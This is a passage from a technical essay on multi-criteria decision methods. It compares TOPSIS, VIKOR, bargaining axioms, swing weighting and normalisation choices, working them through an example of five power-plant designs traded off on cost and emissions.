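B scores 0.438, and A and E both score 1. With five designs, the required advantage is $1/4$, and C's lead of 0.339 exceeds it. VIKOR therefore selects C alone, the same choice as TOPSIS. C has the lowest $Q$ when the weight on cost is between about 0.36 and 0.66, a slightly wider range than its winning range under TOPSIS.

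With a weight of 0.8 on cost, TOPSIS and VIKOR both rank B first. VIKOR's $Q$ is 0.008 for B, 0.052 for A and 0.165 for C. A and C are both within 0.25 of B, so VIKOR returns all three. A board that expected a single answer may find this annoying, but the result is fair, since A has the lower total loss and B has the lower worst shortfall.

In the heating example, the boiler and the heat pump have the best $S$ and the worst $R$, while the hybrid has the reverse, so at $v = 0.5$ all three score 0.5 and VIKOR eliminates nothing. The exact tie is partly an accident of the short list, because rescaling turns any two distinct values into 0 and 1. But the example still shows that the ranking can depend heavily on $v$, since the hybrid ranks first if $v$ is below 0.5 and the other two tie for first if it is above.

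The required advantage is also rather arbitrary. It is 0.25 for five designs and about 0.001 for 1,000, and neither number is based on how large a difference the stakeholders would care about.

### Do people choose by closeness to an ideal?

Opricovic and Tzeng's main objection to TOPSIS is its use of a second reference point, the nadir. They write that being as close as possible to the ideal is "the rationale of human choice", whereas being far from the nadir could be a goal only in a particular situation. They don't say which situations would qualify.

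The first claim is Zeleny's wording, and he offered it as an axiom, though it sounds like a finding from psychology. Opricovic and Tzeng (2007), in *Extended VIKOR method in comparison with outranking methods*, credit him with it and list a decision maker's willingness to approve the solution closest to the ideal among the conditions for using VIKOR. This is a more modest position, because it means the method suits people who already think this way and gives no reason for others to adopt that view.

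The limited evidence comes from bargaining, where the parties can measure an offer by what they gain over having no deal or by what they give up from their best possible deal. *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) describes a negotiation between Nalebuff's company and one 2,000 times its size over how to share a $5 million saving. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that money meant less to it, so it needed more to be equally pleased. Nalebuff's side replied that if money meant so little to the larger company, it could easily give up the $4 million. Both sides appealed to equality, but the larger company measured gains from no deal, while Nalebuff's side measured losses from the ideal.

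Experiments don't settle the matter either. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen in which people divided tokens that were worth more to one of them than to the other, and ended up closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. In data from a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf, however, eight of nine pairs agreed on equal gains or something close. People seem able to reason from either gains or sacrifices. This weakens Opricovic and Tzeng's claim that only one of these is natural, although neither experiment involved choosing from a Pareto front.

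Compromise programming also uses the nadir to some extent, because it measures the shortfall $d_i$ as a share of the range from best to worst. The scale for closeness to the ideal therefore depends on the worst value. Avoiding the nadir entirely would require another common scale, such as money.

### Axioms for the straight-line distance

A more formal defence starts from properties that any reasonable rule ought to have, and proves that only one rule has them all. Voorneveld and van den Nouweland, in *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution*, do this for $p = 2$. They show that choosing the point at the smallest straight-line distance from the ideal is the only rule that satisfies six axioms:

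- Pareto optimality: the rule chooses from the front.
- Symmetry: if the set of feasible outcomes treats all criteria alike, the chosen outcome has equal values on all of them.
- Translation invariance: adding a constant to a criterion adds the same constant to the chosen value.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the rule did not choose leaves the choice alone, provided the ideal point stays where it was.
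- Projection: if every point on the front has the same value on some criterion, the rule can ignore that criterion.
- Scaling: stretching the scale of a criterion changes the chosen shortfalls in a prescribed proportion.

Many compromise rules satisfy the first five axioms, and according to the paper, scaling distinguishes this one. Suppose the front is a straight line on which the shortfalls on cost and emissions always add up to 100 points. With equal weights, the rule splits them 50 and 50. Doubling the scale of cost has the same effect as doubling its weight. In the original points, the rule with $p = 2$ then moves to a shortfall of 20 on cost and 80 on emissions. On the new scale, these are 40 and 80, a ratio of 1 to 2, as the scaling axiom requires. In the original points, the split would have been 0 and 100 with $p = 1$, and about 33 and 67 with $p = \infty$.

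A stakeholder who doubles the weight on cost has no obvious reason to want 20 and 80 in particular. The axiom is almost a description of how straight-line distance behaves, so anyone who doubts that $p = 2$ is the right distance will doubt the axiom too. The theorem is still useful because it shows what a user of the rule must accept. *Axiomatizations of the Euclidean compromise solution* (2011), a later paper, derives the same rule from consistency properties. In this literature, consistency usually means that fixing part of a solution and solving the rest again should give the same answer.

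The 2000-era theorem also assumes that the feasible outcomes form a convex set, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points. A list of five designs is not convex. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) illustrates why the assumption is justified in bargaining theory with a couple who can't agree between the park and the cinema and toss a coin. The toss gives each of them an expected payoff halfway between those of the two outings. A company could also toss a coin between designs A and E, but it would still have to build one of them. Without convexity, more than one point can be nearest to the ideal. A and E would tie if they were the only designs. *Nonconvex bargaining problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys the theory for nonconvex sets.

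### The bargaining result

The best-known result that uses an ideal point supports a different value of $p$. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, consider two parties with a disagreement point (the payoffs they get if talks fail) and an ideal point (the most each could get from a deal the other would still accept). Their solution is the best feasible deal that gives both parties the same fraction of their possible gain. On a graph, it is where the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point crosses the front.

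In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff $t$ between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is $1 - t$ and the candidate's is $\sqrt{t}$, and both get zero if talks fail. The Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff is 0.38, which gives each side 62% of its ideal. John Nash's older solution, which maximises the product of the gains, gives a tariff of 0.33. Minimising distance to the ideal gives 0.25 with $p = 1$, 0.35 with $p = 2$ and 0.38 with $p = \infty$.

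The last figure matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff because, once the disagreement point is at 0 and the ideal at 1 for both parties, maximizing the smaller gain is the same as minimizing the larger sacrifice. With the nadir as the disagreement point, the solution for the five designs is C, which achieves 70% of the range on both criteria. Nalebuff uses this equivalence to show that, on a convex set rescaled in this way and given some weakened versions of Nash's axioms, a rule that gives the same answer whether the parties count gains or sacrifices must select a point between the $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$ solutions.

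Kalai and Smorodinsky's four axioms are Pareto optimality, symmetry, invariance to the scale of each party's payoffs, and individual monotonicity. The last requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear without raising the other party's best possible payoff. Straight-line distance violates it. Suppose the company can choose only A, C or E, and picks C. Then an engineer finds a design that costs €103.6 million and emits 17,200 tonnes. Neither the ideal nor the nadir moves, but the new design is slightly nearer to the ideal than C (0.201 against 0.212 with equal weights), so the rule switches to it and the cost rises by €600,000. With $p = \infty$ the company would have stayed with C. Kıbrıs lists individual monotonicity among the properties of Yu's rules, but this example contradicts that for $p = 2$, even if the company can randomise between designs.

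Whether that counts against straight-line distance depends on who is choosing. A finance director who had bargained for C would feel cheated by the switch, but a single owner who cares about both criteria might gladly spend €600,000 to save 4,800 tonnes.

Using $p = \infty$ also has a drawback, because only the largest shortfall counts. A design with shortfalls of 0.5 and 0.4 ties with one that has shortfalls of 0.5 and 0.2, although the second dominates the first. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to any number of parties with a rule that breaks such ties by first making the smallest gain as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

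### Which axioms are open to dispute

Pareto optimality is about as safe as an axiom can be here, but symmetry is less safe. Kıbrıs explains that symmetry fits parties with equal bargaining power, and Nash's solution has weighted versions for parties whose power differs. Cost and emissions have no bargaining power unless somebody represents each of them, and stakeholders set weights because they don't regard the criteria as equal. An analyst can apply symmetry after weighting, but whether that is justified depends on what the weights mean.

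Independence of irrelevant alternatives has been controversial since Nash used it, and doubts about it led Kalai and Smorodinsky to replace it with monotonicity. Kıbrıs also mentions a broader complaint that all these theories are based only on the payoffs, so two disputes with the same payoffs get the same solution even if one is about a tariff and the other about a hospital.

Such doubts are harder to overlook because plausible sets of axioms lead to different rules. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) derives yet another rule from five axioms that it calls uncontroversial. This rule gives each of $n$ parties $1/n$ of their ideal payoff and divides the remainder equally. The fact that a rule minimises a distance does not mean much either. Pfingsten and Wagener show in *Bargaining solutions as social compromises* that many well-known bargaining solutions are nearest to, or farthest from,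 some reference point under a suitable measure of distance.

The dispute over scale matters most in practice, because range normalisation treats the full range of every criterion as equally important. The extended version of VIKOR reports the trade-off rate implied by the weights and ranges, and lets the decision maker reject it. For the five designs with equal weights, €10 million of cost counts the same as 40,000 tonnes of emissions, or €250 for each tonne a year. If the company would pay €500, VIKOR changes the weights to one third on cost and two thirds on emissions. D then has the lowest $Q$, and the recommended set is C, D and E. Opricovic and Tzeng admit that people find it very difficult to supply such a figure.

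## The case for asking stakeholders about trade-offs

Decision analysts think it is worth asking stakeholders how much they must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another, because a weight has no definite meaning without that figure. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard version of this view in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002), Keeney calls this figure a value trade-off and describes 12 mistakes that stop people from stating useful ones.

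On this view, nobody can say how important cost is before knowing what the options cost. UK government guidance from 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of buying a family car. Most buyers would call safety very important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it hardly helps to choose between them.

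Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) give a numerical example of the same point in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?* A tenant thinks that cutting the rent from $300 to $280 is as good as cutting the distance to work from 15 miles to 5. Each criterion is scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and the rent cut is worth 10 points and the shorter commute 50. For the two gains to count equally, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If 15 and 5 miles were the worst and best distances on the list, the shorter commute would be worth 100 points, and rent would need ten times the weight, even though the tenant's preferences were the same.

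*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) cites Belton and Stewart's 2002 textbook for the practical rule that weights should be chosen to fit whatever scale the scores use.

### The additive value function

The usual model in this tradition is the additive value function:

$$v(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, v_i(x), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Each $v_i$ converts one criterion into a value from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight on that criterion. If every $v_i$ is a straight line, this is a weighted sum of range-normalised values. But a $v_i$ can also curve, so a stakeholder can say that the first tonnes of carbon dioxide saved matter more than the last. Such a curve can let a solution in a dent in the front win. With straight lines and equal weights, the hybrid heating system scores 0.42 and its two rivals 0.50. If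 the housing association thinks the first 20 tonnes are worth 60% of the full 60-tonne saving, the hybrid scores 0.55 and wins.

An additive function can't represent everyone's preferences. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give the condition for three or more criteria, which is that how someone trades off any group of criteria must not depend on the levels of the others. With only two criteria, there are no others, so the theory needs a different condition. Roughly, moving to another emissions level must multiply the rate of exchange between cost and emissions by the same factor at every cost. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, call a failure to find independent criteria "a serious trap for the unwary analyst". Like TOPSIS, an additive function can't represent the stakeholder who would accept a noisy plant only if it were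 very clean.

Finding the curves is harder than it looks. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by its quality times the square root of its length in years, with consumption held fixed. This person would naturally say that 0.6 is halfway between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1. But the additive function needs the point where the person would give up the same number of years for either part of the improvement, which is about 0.45. Starting from 50 years in each case, the person would give up 40 to go from 0.2 to 0.45 or from 0.45 to 1. An analyst who used 0.6 could rank the options wrongly.

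Smith and Dyer say that almost nobody asks the trade-off question properly, because the trade-offs are so hard to make. Most analysts instead ask stakeholders directly for the halfway point. That is safe if an improvement on one criterion feels equally large whatever the levels of the other criteria, and analysts can ask stakeholders whether this holds.

### Swing weighting on the five designs

Swing weighting is the most common way to get the weights. With the five plant designs from earlier, the company's board would go through these steps:

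1. The analyst describes an imaginary plant with the worst value on both criteria, a cost of €110 million and emissions of 50,000 tonnes a year.
2. The board says which criterion it would rather move to its best value: cost, down to €100 million, or emissions, down to 10,000 tonnes. It picks emissions, and the analyst gives that swing 100 points.
3. The board compares the other swing with this one. It decides that saving €10 million is worth as much as cutting emissions from 50,000 to 30,000 tonnes. That is half of the emissions swing, so cost gets 50 points.
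4. The analyst divides by the total of 150, which gives weights of one third on cost and two thirds on emissions.

The third step implies that every annual tonne is worth the same €500, and the board can check whether it accepts that price. Keeney and Raiffa also describe pricing out, in which the analyst uses such prices to convert everything except money into money and then compares the totals.

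| Design | Additive value | Cost plus emissions at €500 a tonne (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 125 |
| B | 0.533 | 119 |
| C | 0.700 | 114 |
| D | 0.733 | 113 |
| E | 0.667 | 115 |

D ranks first in both columns because the additive value is the total cost on another scale. The board doesn't have to be certain about the €500. Going from C to D costs €375 per tonne saved, and going from D to E costs €1,000 per tonne, so D is the best choice at any price in between.

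Assuming a straight line for emissions matters more. Suppose the board would pay as much to get from 50,000 to 36,000 tonnes as from 36,000 to 10,000. If the emissions curve is two straight lines meeting at 36,000, and the board stands by its judgement about the €10 million, the weight on cost rises to 0.38. C then beats D by 0.743 to 0.724. TOPSIS has no step for asking the board about this, although an analyst could use such a curve to convert the emissions figures beforehand.

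Using swing weights in TOPSIS does not fully solve the problem, because TOPSIS does not preserve the trade-off rate they represent. For example, a board willing to pay €1,400 per tonne saved should choose E, which saves 4,000 more tonnes than D at an extra cost of €1,000 per tonne. The board's €1,400 rate corresponds to a weight of about 0.15 on cost, but TOPSIS chooses D at that weight.

### Do people adjust their weights?

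Weights that depend on ranges have to change when the ranges do. If design E drops out, costs run only from €100 million to €106 million, and emissions from 14,000 to 50,000 tonnes. At €500 a tonne, the correct weights become one quarter on cost and three quarters on emissions, and D still wins. But if the board keeps its old weights, C beats D by 0.685 to 0.667, even though the board still values a tonne at €500.

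Experiments suggest that people often do keep their old weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had 24 psychology students weight six criteria for choosing an apartment and six for siting a natural gas plant. The researchers then changed the range of one criterion in each problem and asked for new weights. Four students couldn't follow the instructions. The other 20 produced 40 new sets of weights. Of these, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and 5 didn't change. Only one was correct, although the instructions had told the students to take ranges into account.

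In their second experiment, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt said they considered a car's mileage twice as important as its weight in pounds, then doubled the mileage of every car on the list. Because the range of mileage had doubled, the ratio of importance should have doubled too, to four to one. Of 34 students, 24 said that nothing should change and 5 gave the right answer. A second group, whose instructions implied that a change was necessary, mostly changed the ratio in the wrong direction, but the experimenters suspect that the wording confused them.

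Later researchers measured the size of the adjustment with a range sensitivity index. It compares the odds $o = w/(1-w)$ of a weight $w$ before and after the change:

$$\text{RSI} = \frac{o_{\text{stated}} - o_{\text{old}}}{o_{\text{correct}} - o_{\text{old}}}$$

A score of 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount. In the car question, the odds should rise from 2:1 to 4:1, so a student who answered 3:1 would score 0.5.

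The index comes from von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. They varied the attribute ranges and got weights either by asking people for ratios directly or by using a regression procedure. The weights adjusted too little to the ranges with both methods, and direct ratios did worse. Monat gives their scores as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

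*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments comparing three weighting methods. According to Monat, direct importance weights scored 0.12 for range sensitivity, swing weights 0.62, and weights from explicit trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. Asking about swings or trade-offs therefore helps a lot, but people still adjust their weights too little. Trade-off questions also had their own bias, giving more weight to the most important criterion than the other two methods did.

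These differences can change a decision. Without design E, the board needs an index above one third to stay with D. It would switch to C at Fischer's figure for direct weights and stay with D at his figure for swing weights.

The analytic hierarchy process, which often supplies the weights for TOPSIS, seems to share the weakness of direct weights. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that this process and direct ratios were both significantly less sensitive to ranges than swing and trade-off weights. *Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance*, however, found that ranges affected all five measures it tested, including people's own ratings of importance. Those effects may still be too small, as they were with Fischer's swing weights.

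### A fixed scale instead

Monat instead concludes from the same experiments that, if people think of importance as stable, analysts should stop asking them to adjust it and use a fixed scale. For example, a car buyer draws on experience to name an excellent price and a terrible one, and the analyst scores the actual prices on the scale between them.

Monat tried this with 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who compared three cars priced within $200 of each other. The lower and upper price limits they set averaged about $18,000 and $31,000. With swing weights, six people ended up preferring the cheapest car to one that cost $100 more and was slightly better on mileage and style. With importance weights on the fixed scale, nobody did. Monat treats the six results as errors, but a buyer might sensibly prefer to keep the $100.

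The weights themselves are better evidence. Among people for whom the two methods disagreed, the median swing weight on price was 0.33, almost the same as the 0.36 they had given price in general. Among those for whom the methods agreed, it was 0.11. The first group apparently answered the swing question with their general view of price.

Monat's proposal is closer to the decision analysts' view than it sounds, because it still attaches each weight to a stated range. The difference is that this range stays the same when options are added or removed. The proposal also assumes that people have such a range in mind when they say that price matters most, which Monat admits is a hypothesis.

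### Reacting to actual solutions

With interactive methods, analysts learn about trade-offs from stakeholders' reactions. In the reference-point method, which Andrzej Wierzbicki developed around 1980, stakeholders state the values they would like to reach instead of weights. If $q_i$ is the target for criterion $i$ and lower values are better, the computer looks for the solution that minimises

$$\max_i \frac{f_i(x) - q_i}{f_i^{\text{worst}} - f_i^{\text{best}}}$$

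The formula scores each solution by its largest shortfall from the stakeholders' target, with each shortfall measured as a share of that criterion's range. This resembles the Chebyshev distance to the ideal point, but the stakeholders choose the target and can move it. A target that is too modest does no harm, because the score can go below zero and the search continues after the target is met. Analysts usually add a small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls so that a dominated solution can't be chosen in a tie.

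Suppose the board asks for €102 million and 20,000 tonnes. No design offers both. C misses by 0.10 at most, while B and D miss by 0.40, so the computer shows C. After seeing what it can get for that budget, the board decides it could go up to €106 million for something near 12,000 tonnes. D misses the new target by only 0.05, and the board accepts it. Without anyone mentioning a weight or a price, the board has shown that it would pay at least €375 a tonne. If it then turns down E, it has also shown that it would not pay €1,000 a tonne.

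In NIMBUS, an interactive method that Kaisa Miettinen helped develop, the stakeholder looks at the current solution and sorts the criteria into those that should improve, those that are fine as they are, and those that may get worse. The stakeholder can also set limits. From C, the board could say that emissions should fall and cost may rise to €106 million, which also leads to D.

Learning along the way can make the result depend on where the search starts and how long the board keeps going. A board that sees C first may settle for it without finding out that it would have preferred D. Stakeholders must also be available throughout an interactive search, although the software is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Blank and Deb note that analysts can use the decision tools in their package during a run to imitate interactive optimisation.

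### Putting preferences into the search

All of this assumes that the search has found the solutions the stakeholders would like. An evolutionary algorithm that searches the whole front may return few solutions in the part they care about. Timp, Yorke-Smith and Wolfert (2026) therefore build the preferences into the search in *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with Preference-Guided Metaheuristics*.

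In their method, each stakeholder has a preference function for every objective that converts the objective's value into a score from 0 to 100. The algorithm standardises these scores by subtracting their mean among the current candidates and dividing by their standard deviation, then multiplies them by the weights and adds them up. It uses this total, instead of NSGA-II's sorting into layers, to determine which candidates do well in the next round. Because the standardised scores depend on the other candidates, totals from different rounds aren't comparable, so the algorithm keeps putting the best solution found so far back into the pool.

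Timp and colleagues tested two versions on nine standard problems at 16 levels of difficulty, 56 delivery-routing problems and ten ship-scheduling problems. When the stakeholders had conflicting preferences, one version beat algorithms that search for the whole Pareto front on the standard problems, and the other beat a weighted-sum search on the routing and ship-scheduling problems. Most of the advantage disappeared when the stakeholders agreed.

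This is decent evidence that a search works better when it optimises the measure used to judge its results. We can't infer much from it about whether stakeholders would be happier with those results, because Timp and colleagues made up the preferences and compared the algorithms by the same score that their method maximises. They also used linear preference functions, which make the total a weighted sum of the objectives for any given pool of candidates. A weighted sum can't pick a solution from a non-convex part of the front, but nonlinear preference functions could.

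Standardising also brings back the problem with ranges. If a stakeholder gives cost and emissions equal weight, those weights put the price of an annual tonne of emissions at about €246 when all five plant designs are candidates, but at about €167 without design E. A decision analyst would want the stakeholder to set that price, and would want it to change only when she changes her mind.

### Time and skill

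Supporters of TOPSIS can reply that most committees have neither the time nor the expertise for this. The UK guidance partly supports this view. It says that weights must not come from importance alone, but it calls the full process "time and resource intensive" and tells departments to use it only when they need to. It asks for professionally trained facilitators and at least half a day for all but the simplest scoring meetings. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* offers a lighter version that replaces value functions with direct ratings, though users still have to weight the criteria.

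The burden grows with the number of criteria. Smith and Dyer mention a US Air Force study that compared 43 ideas for future systems on 134 criteria, each with its own value function. The project teams first agreed on the general shape of each function. This shortcut assumes that people can judge improvements on one criterion without thinking about the rest.

People also seem less comfortable with swing weights. In Monat's car experiment, 67% preferred giving importance weights and 21% preferred swing weights, which some described as more confusing. This preference is a poor guide to accuracy, since direct importance weights had the lowest range sensitivity in Fischer's experiments. Importance weights aren't always easy to give, either. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's second group, 13 of 35 students couldn't produce two weights that added up to one.

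A stronger reply is that the errors may not matter much. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' faulty weights led to a different best option in only 3 of 40 cases. But the correct adjustments in that experiment were small, typically under 20%. Monat argues that the danger is greatest when a heavily weighted criterion barely varies between the options, as with the three car prices.

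None of these studies compared how long committees take with swing weights and with TOPSIS, so the size of the extra burden is largely a matter of opinion. It depends on where the TOPSIS weights come from. With six criteria, swing weighting takes one ranking and five comparisons, while the analytic hierarchy process takes 15 comparisons. A committee that already uses the analytic hierarchy process would answer fewer questions if it switched to swing weighting, though each would probably need more thought.

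## Whether a stated weight has the influence intended

TOPSIS applies a committee's weights to normalised values of cost and emissions rather than to the raw figures, and normalisation can spread one criterion's values far apart while squeezing another's together. Susmaga and colleagues point out that weights have the effect experts expect only if the criteria are suitably normalised first. For the five plant designs, TOPSIS with vector normalisation ranks the second most expensive plant first, even with a weight of 80% on cost.

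### The effective weight

Let $N_i$ be the number that vector normalisation divides criterion $i$ by, the square root of the sum of squares of its values. Let $R_i$ be the criterion's range, the gap between its best and worst values. Along this criterion, a solution's weighted distance from the ideal is

$$w_i \, \frac{|f_i(x) - f_i^{\text{best}}|}{N_i} = \left(w_i \, \frac{R_i}{N_i}\right) \frac{|f_i(x) - f_i^{\text{best}}|}{R_i}$$

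The right-hand side only multiplies and divides by $R_i$, but its last fraction is the shortfall under range normalisation. The same step works for the distance from the nadir. So TOPSIS with vector normalisation and weights $w_i$ gives exactly the same scores as TOPSIS with range normalisation and the weights

$$e_i = w_i \, \frac{R_i}{N_i}$$

These are the effective weights. Multiplying them all by the same positive number scales both distances equally and doesn't change the score, so an analyst can rescale them to sum to 1. Under range normalisation, every criterion has a range of 1, so the effective weights equal the stated ones.

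The ratio $R_i/N_i$ depends on how much a criterion varies relative to its typical size, measured here by its root mean square. For the five designs, cost varies by €10 million around a typical value of about €104 million, or 9.6%. Emissions vary by 40,000 tonnes around a typical 30,000, or 132%. Dividing both percentages by $\sqrt{5}$, because there are five designs, gives ratios of 0.043 and 0.591. If the company states equal weights, emissions therefore get 13.76 times the effective weight of cost, and cost's share falls from 50% to 6.8%.

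### The five designs under both normalisations

The weights at which the company's choice changes follow from setting two scores equal. Two designs have the same score when their ratios of $D^+$ to $D^-$ are the same. Write $k = w/(1-w)$ for the odds on cost, where $w$ is its weight. Under range normalisation, B and C tie when

$$\frac{0.01k^2 + 0.4225}{0.81k^2 + 0.1225} = \frac{0.09}{0.49}$$

The left side is the squared ratio for B and the right side is the squared ratio for C, which doesn't depend on the weights. The solution is $k \approx 1.70$, a cost weight of 0.63. Under vector normalisation, the stated odds have to be 13.76 times as high to have the same effect, which means odds of 23.4 and a cost weight of 0.96. The other boundaries move in the same way:

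| Winner | Cost weight, range normalisation | Cost weight, vector normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| E | Below 0.13 | Below 0.67 |
| D | 0.13 to 0.39 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| C | 0.39 to 0.63 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| B | 0.63 to 0.86 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| A | Above 0.86 | Above 0.99 |

If a company puts 80% of the weight on cost, TOPSIS chooses plant B with range normalisation and plant D with vector normalisation. The vector scores are 0.819 for D, 0.775 for E, 0.700 for C, 0.402 for B and 0.225 for A, so A, the cheapest plant, comes last. Vector normalisation reduces the effective weight on cost to 22.5%. The company would have to state a weight of 98.2% for the effective weight to be 80%.

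A's score of 0.225 equals the effective weight on cost. This follows from having two criteria, because the extreme point that is best on the first criterion is at distance $e_1$ from the nadir and $e_2$ from the ideal, so its score is $e_1/(e_1 + e_2)$. A reader can therefore get the effective weights for any two-criterion front from the TOPSIS scores of the cheapest and the cleanest designs.

In a weighted sum with equal weights, an annual tonne is worth €250 under range normalisation and about €3,440 under vector normalisation.

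### What vector normalisation gets right

Reducing the influence of a criterion that barely varies is sometimes right. Suppose the five costs ran only from €100 million to €101 million, with the designs spaced in the same proportions. Choosing B over E would then save €900,000 and add 26,000 tonnes of emissions a year, or €35 for each extra tonne. In the original table, B saved €9 million for the same extra emissions, or €346 a tonne. With 80% of the weight on cost, the company would still choose B under range normalisation, because the normalised values would be the same as before, but vector normalisation would move the choice to E.

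Decision analysts use swing weighting to have people make this kind of adjustment themselves. If a committee has stated general importance without looking at the ranges, vector normalisation roughly corrects for that. It is also easy to interpret when zero on each criterion means none, because equal weights then treat a change of 1% of typical cost the same as a change of 1% of typical emissions.

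However, the size of the correction depends on the zero point from which the analyst measures cost. Suppose every cost figure in the original table includes €90 million for land that the company has already bought. The land makes no difference to which plant is better. But if the analyst leaves it out, the costs run from €10 million to €20 million, and the ratio of range to norm for cost rises from 0.043 to 0.309. A stated weight of 80% on cost then gives an effective weight of 68%, and TOPSIS ranks B first instead of D. With range normalisation, B ranks first whether or not the land is included.

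In the mountain example from Opricovic and Tzeng, new scales for risk and altitude changed the winner for the same reason. The risk ratings are 1, 2 and 5 in the original units and 6, 7 and 10 in the new ones. Here are all the published scores, with the effective weights they imply:

| Mountain | Original units | New units | Range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest and lowest | 0.762 | 0.489 | 0.500 |
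| Middle | 0.722 | 0.612 | 0.617 |
| Riskiest and highest | 0.238 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| Effective weight on risk | 76% | 49% | 50% |

The climber states equal weights throughout. The middle mountain wins whenever the effective weight on risk is between 42% and 70%. In the original units that weight is 76%, so the safest mountain wins, but in the new units it falls back inside the interval. Renumbering the risk scale alone would have been enough, since it lowers the effective weight on risk to 56%. Opricovic and Tzeng also report an interval for VIKOR, which uses range normalisation. The middle mountain is VIKOR's only recommendation when the stated weight on risk is between 0.415 and 0.630. That interval is the same in both sets of units, so a climber can compare it with her own view of risk.

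### Other ways to normalise

The formula for the effective weight covers any method that divides a criterion's values by a constant, whether or not it first subtracts another constant. Two common alternatives divide by the largest value or by the sum of the values. The next table shows all four methods applied to the five designs.

| Divide by | Effective cost weight, 50% stated | Winner | Effective cost weight, 80% stated | Winner |
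|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 50% | C | 80% | B |
| Largest value | 10% | E | 31% | D |
| Square root of sum of squares | 7% | E | 23% | D |
| Sum of values | 6% | E | 20% | D |

The last three methods divide by some measure of a criterion's size, so they agree with one another, while range normalisation stands apart.

The formula used for criteria on which lower is better can also change a weight's influence. According to *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024), the original TOPSIS applies the same vector formula to every criterion, while a separate formula for such criteria subtracts the result from 1. This choice doesn't matter for TOPSIS, because subtracting from 1 reverses the scale and leaves every distance unchanged. The choice of formula can matter a lot when values are divided by the largest value instead. The same review lists a formula that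 divides the smallest value by each solution's own value, so equal reductions count more at lower values. Under that formula, cutting emissions from 14,000 to 10,000 tonnes counts more than three times as much as cutting them from 50,000 to 36,000.

Hashemkhani Zolfani, Yazdani and colleagues (2020) try logarithms in *A VIKOR and TOPSIS Focused Reanalysis of the MADM Methods*. They divide the logarithm of each value by the sum of the logarithms for that criterion. They rank four suppliers to a construction company in Madrid and find that TOPSIS gives the same order as before, while in a second example with eight alternatives its order changes slightly. Their figures for ordinary TOPSIS contain a mistake, since they leave the first alternative out of the sum of squares and don't take the square root. (Correct vector normalisation gives the same order of suppliers.)

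Logarithms also make the result depend on units again, a problem that even vector normalisation avoids. Recording the five designs' emissions in tonnes instead of thousands of tonnes adds the same amount to every logarithm. The differences between designs stay the same, but the sum they are divided by more than triples, so the influence of emissions falls to less than a third of its previous level.

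Readers therefore cannot interpret a paper's weights unless it specifies the normalisation method, which the name "TOPSIS" does not identify. Costa and colleagues demonstrate what they call traditional TOPSIS on ten alternatives with equal weights, but their software applies range normalisation.

### What simulations can settle

Chakraborty and Yeh (2009) tested the same four methods on random data in *A Simulation Comparison of Normalization Procedures for TOPSIS*. They generated 10,000 decision matrices of each size, with 4 to 20 alternatives and 4 to 20 criteria, and gave all the criteria equal weight. They counted how often each method produced the same ranking as the other three. Vector normalisation agreed with the others most often at every size, and range normalisation agreed least. They conclude that the results justify using vector normalisation with TOPSIS.

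This measure rewards agreement between methods, and three of the four methods use nearly the same rule. In a second experiment, Chakraborty and Yeh raised the lower limit of each criterion in steps until all its values lay between 90% and 100% of the maximum. The three methods that divide by a criterion's largest value, sum or norm agreed more and more, while range normalisation continued to differ from them. This is expected from the effective weights. When a criterion's values are close together, all three divisors are nearly proportional to its average, so the three methods give nearly the same effective weights. Their agreement doesn't show whether those weights are the ones a stakeholder wanted.

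Chakraborty and Yeh's third experiment tested how sensitive rankings were to weights. They started with equal weights on eight criteria, then raised one weight at a time in steps of 0.0001 until the ranking changed. They considered a normalisation method better if it took a larger weight change to alter the ranking. Vector normalisation was best in five of six settings, and range normalisation was worst in all six.

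Low sensitivity to the weights is useful if they are noisy guesses, but a flaw if they are instructions. The five designs show that a method can look robust for the wrong reason. From equal weights, the weight on cost has to rise by 0.17 to change the choice under vector normalisation, compared with 0.13 under range normalisation. Vector normalisation does better on this test, but it chooses E, the most expensive plant, and keeps choosing it because cost has little effect on the ranking.

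Random matrices can't show which ranking is right, because nobody has preferences about them. A more useful experiment would be to ask people for their weights and, separately, their choices, then see which normalisation reproduces those choices.

### Weights inside the square

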